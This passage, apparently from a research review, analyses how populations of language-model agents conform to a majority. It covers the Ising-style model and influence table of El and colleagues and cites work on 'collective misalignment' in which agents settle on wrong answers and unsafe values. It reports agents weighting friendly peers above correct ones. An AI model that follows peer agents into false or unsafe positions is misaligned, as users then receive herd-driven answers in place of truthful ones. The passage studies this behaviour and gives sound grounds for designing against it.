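The decline in β may also be specific to older models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured β for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents, and found that it stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew.

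### Agreeing on a convention and agreeing on a fact

If agents only need a common word for something, either word will do, so following the majority is the right policy and a high majority force is a strength. Even the thousandth agent to adopt the common word makes the convention more useful.

On a question of fact, an agent that repeats the common answer adds no evidence unless it has checked the answer itself. The majority force that helps agents agree on a word could also make them settle on a wrong answer and keep it.

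The formula shows how this could happen to agents that individually lean towards the better option. If a preference of 0.3 for that option is added inside the tanh and β is 2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the better option about 65% of the time. But if about two thirds of a large group start with the worse option, the majority force outweighs the preference, and the group settles into a state where about 95% of its members choose the worse option at any time.

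Neither the naming game nor the 1,000-agent study had right answers, so separate tests are needed to find out whether real models get trapped like this on factual questions. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints in which the same mechanism could lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values.

### Ten thousand communities that exchanged reasons

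El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, provide the best evidence that large groups can move towards the truth. They ran more than 10,000 communities, nearly all with 32 copies of one small model. The questions were competition mathematics problems with one right and one plausible wrong option, or political statements to agree or disagree with. For the mathematics, each agent's prompt contained a worked solution to a different problem, to give it its own expertise.

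Each agent first gave an answer, then sent the agents it was connected to a two-sentence message with its strongest reason. Recipients saw each message labeled as coming from colleagues they tended to agree with or colleagues they tended to disagree with. All agents then answered again, for eight rounds. El and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's answers varied, so that the agents would have something to discuss.

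On the mathematics problems, groups changed from a wrong majority to a right one more often than from a right one to a wrong one. This tendency held for all four models and was strongest with GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B and Qwen3.5-9B.

To explain the changes, El and colleagues fitted an equation that physicists use for magnets, the Ising model. Each agent's answer is +1 or −1. Its chance of answering +1 in the next round is σ(*h*), where σ converts any number to a probability and

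h = a × (sum of friendly peers' answers) + b × (sum of unfriendly peers' answers) + g.

Here *a* and *b* measure the influence of the two kinds of peer, and *g* is the agent's own leaning on the question. If *a* is 1, *g* is 0, two friendly peers answer +1 and one friendly peer answers −1, then *h* is 1 and the agent answers +1 with 73% probability. De Marzo and colleagues' formula is the special case in which everyone hears everyone else equally.

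The equation predicted behaviour well on new mathematics problems. On a measure where predicting no change scores 50%, it scored 76–86% for the next round and 61–69% for all eight rounds predicted from the starting answers. It did about as well for mixed groups of 64 agents, half GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

El and colleagues then fitted separate pulls for peers that were right and peers that were wrong. Adding up their coefficients gives these values:

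| | Friendly, right | Friendly, wrong | Unfriendly, right | Unfriendly, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.22 | 2.91 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.04 | 1.78 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.12 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Peers with the right answer were in every case more influential than equally friendly peers with the wrong one, though only by a modest 11–17% among friendly peers. The friendly label mattered much more than being right. A friendly peer with the wrong answer was always more influential than an unfriendly peer with the right one.

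El and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to the advantage of right peers, but that advantage may have another source. Suppose right and wrong messages are equally persuasive, but agents have some tendency of their own to pick the right option. The fitted *g* would largely miss this tendency because it comes from a coarse summary of the question and the persona. If the tendency is worth *t* and an agent has *n* peers, the fit can add *t*/*n* to the estimated influence of each peer that is right and subtract *t*/*n* from that of each peer that is wrong. This would produce a pattern like the one in the table. Asking the agents again without any messages would show how much of the effect is real persuasion.

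The agents' first answers were also unusually poor. The prompt asked for a gut answer and forbade working through the problem, so a peer's message may have been the first piece of reasoning an agent saw. The agent's accuracy might have risen as much if it had worked through the problem alone. The experiment is a fair comparison between talking and not talking, but it does not show that talking improves accuracy more than independent reasoning would.

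Interaction also shifted groups' answers in ways unrelated to whether the answers were true. On political statements, the share of groups leaning right rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma and from 52% to 67% with Qwen. It rose slightly with GPT-4o-mini and hardly changed with Llama. On the mathematics problems, the share of Llama groups choosing one of the two answer positions fell from 39% to 16%, although the correct answer was in that position half the time. At 16%, the groups can be right on at most about 66% of the questions.

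### Why some populations herd and others improve

The four experiments gave agents very different information:

| | What an agent saw | Was there a right answer? | Could it change its choice later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Total recommendations for each song | No | No |
| Flint and colleagues | Its own last five encounters | No | Yes |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Everyone's current choice | No | Yes |
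| El and colleagues | Its peers' latest answers, each with a reason | Yes, in mathematics | Yes |

The most obvious explanation for the better result in mathematics is that agents see each other's reasons. Unlike a count of how many agents chose an answer, a reason can be checked, and checking a step in a calculation is often easier than finding it. Song lyrics don't allow this kind of check, because no argument can prove that one song deserves a recommendation. But if agents already lean towards the right answer, answering repeatedly and following the majority could raise accuracy without any agent judging the reasons.

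The way choices accumulate probably matters as well. In the song worlds, an early recommendation stayed in the count permanently. El and colleagues' agents read only the latest messages, so an early error could disappear once the agents that made it changed their answers. These agents also all answered before exchanging messages, which gave each group 32 separate first opinions, while in the song worlds only the first agent chose without seeing earlier recommendations.

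Even so, chance remained important in the mathematics and political groups. El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same agents, question and connections, and the runs often developed differently, much as the parallel song worlds did.

Messages don't guarantee progress towards the truth either. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) builds on El and colleagues' work and examines the effects of how many messages an agent reads and how a claim is worded. With one of its three models, groups agreed with the claim whether or not it was true.

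None of the four main experiments let agents tell each other how confident they were. Sharing confidence could in principle weaken a cascade, because an agent that is only following others could report low confidence, and later agents could discount its choice. This would work only if its stated confidence reflected its own judgement of the question. If agreement with the crowd raises an agent's stated confidence, as agreement with a partner tends to do in debates, sharing confidence could strengthen the cascade.
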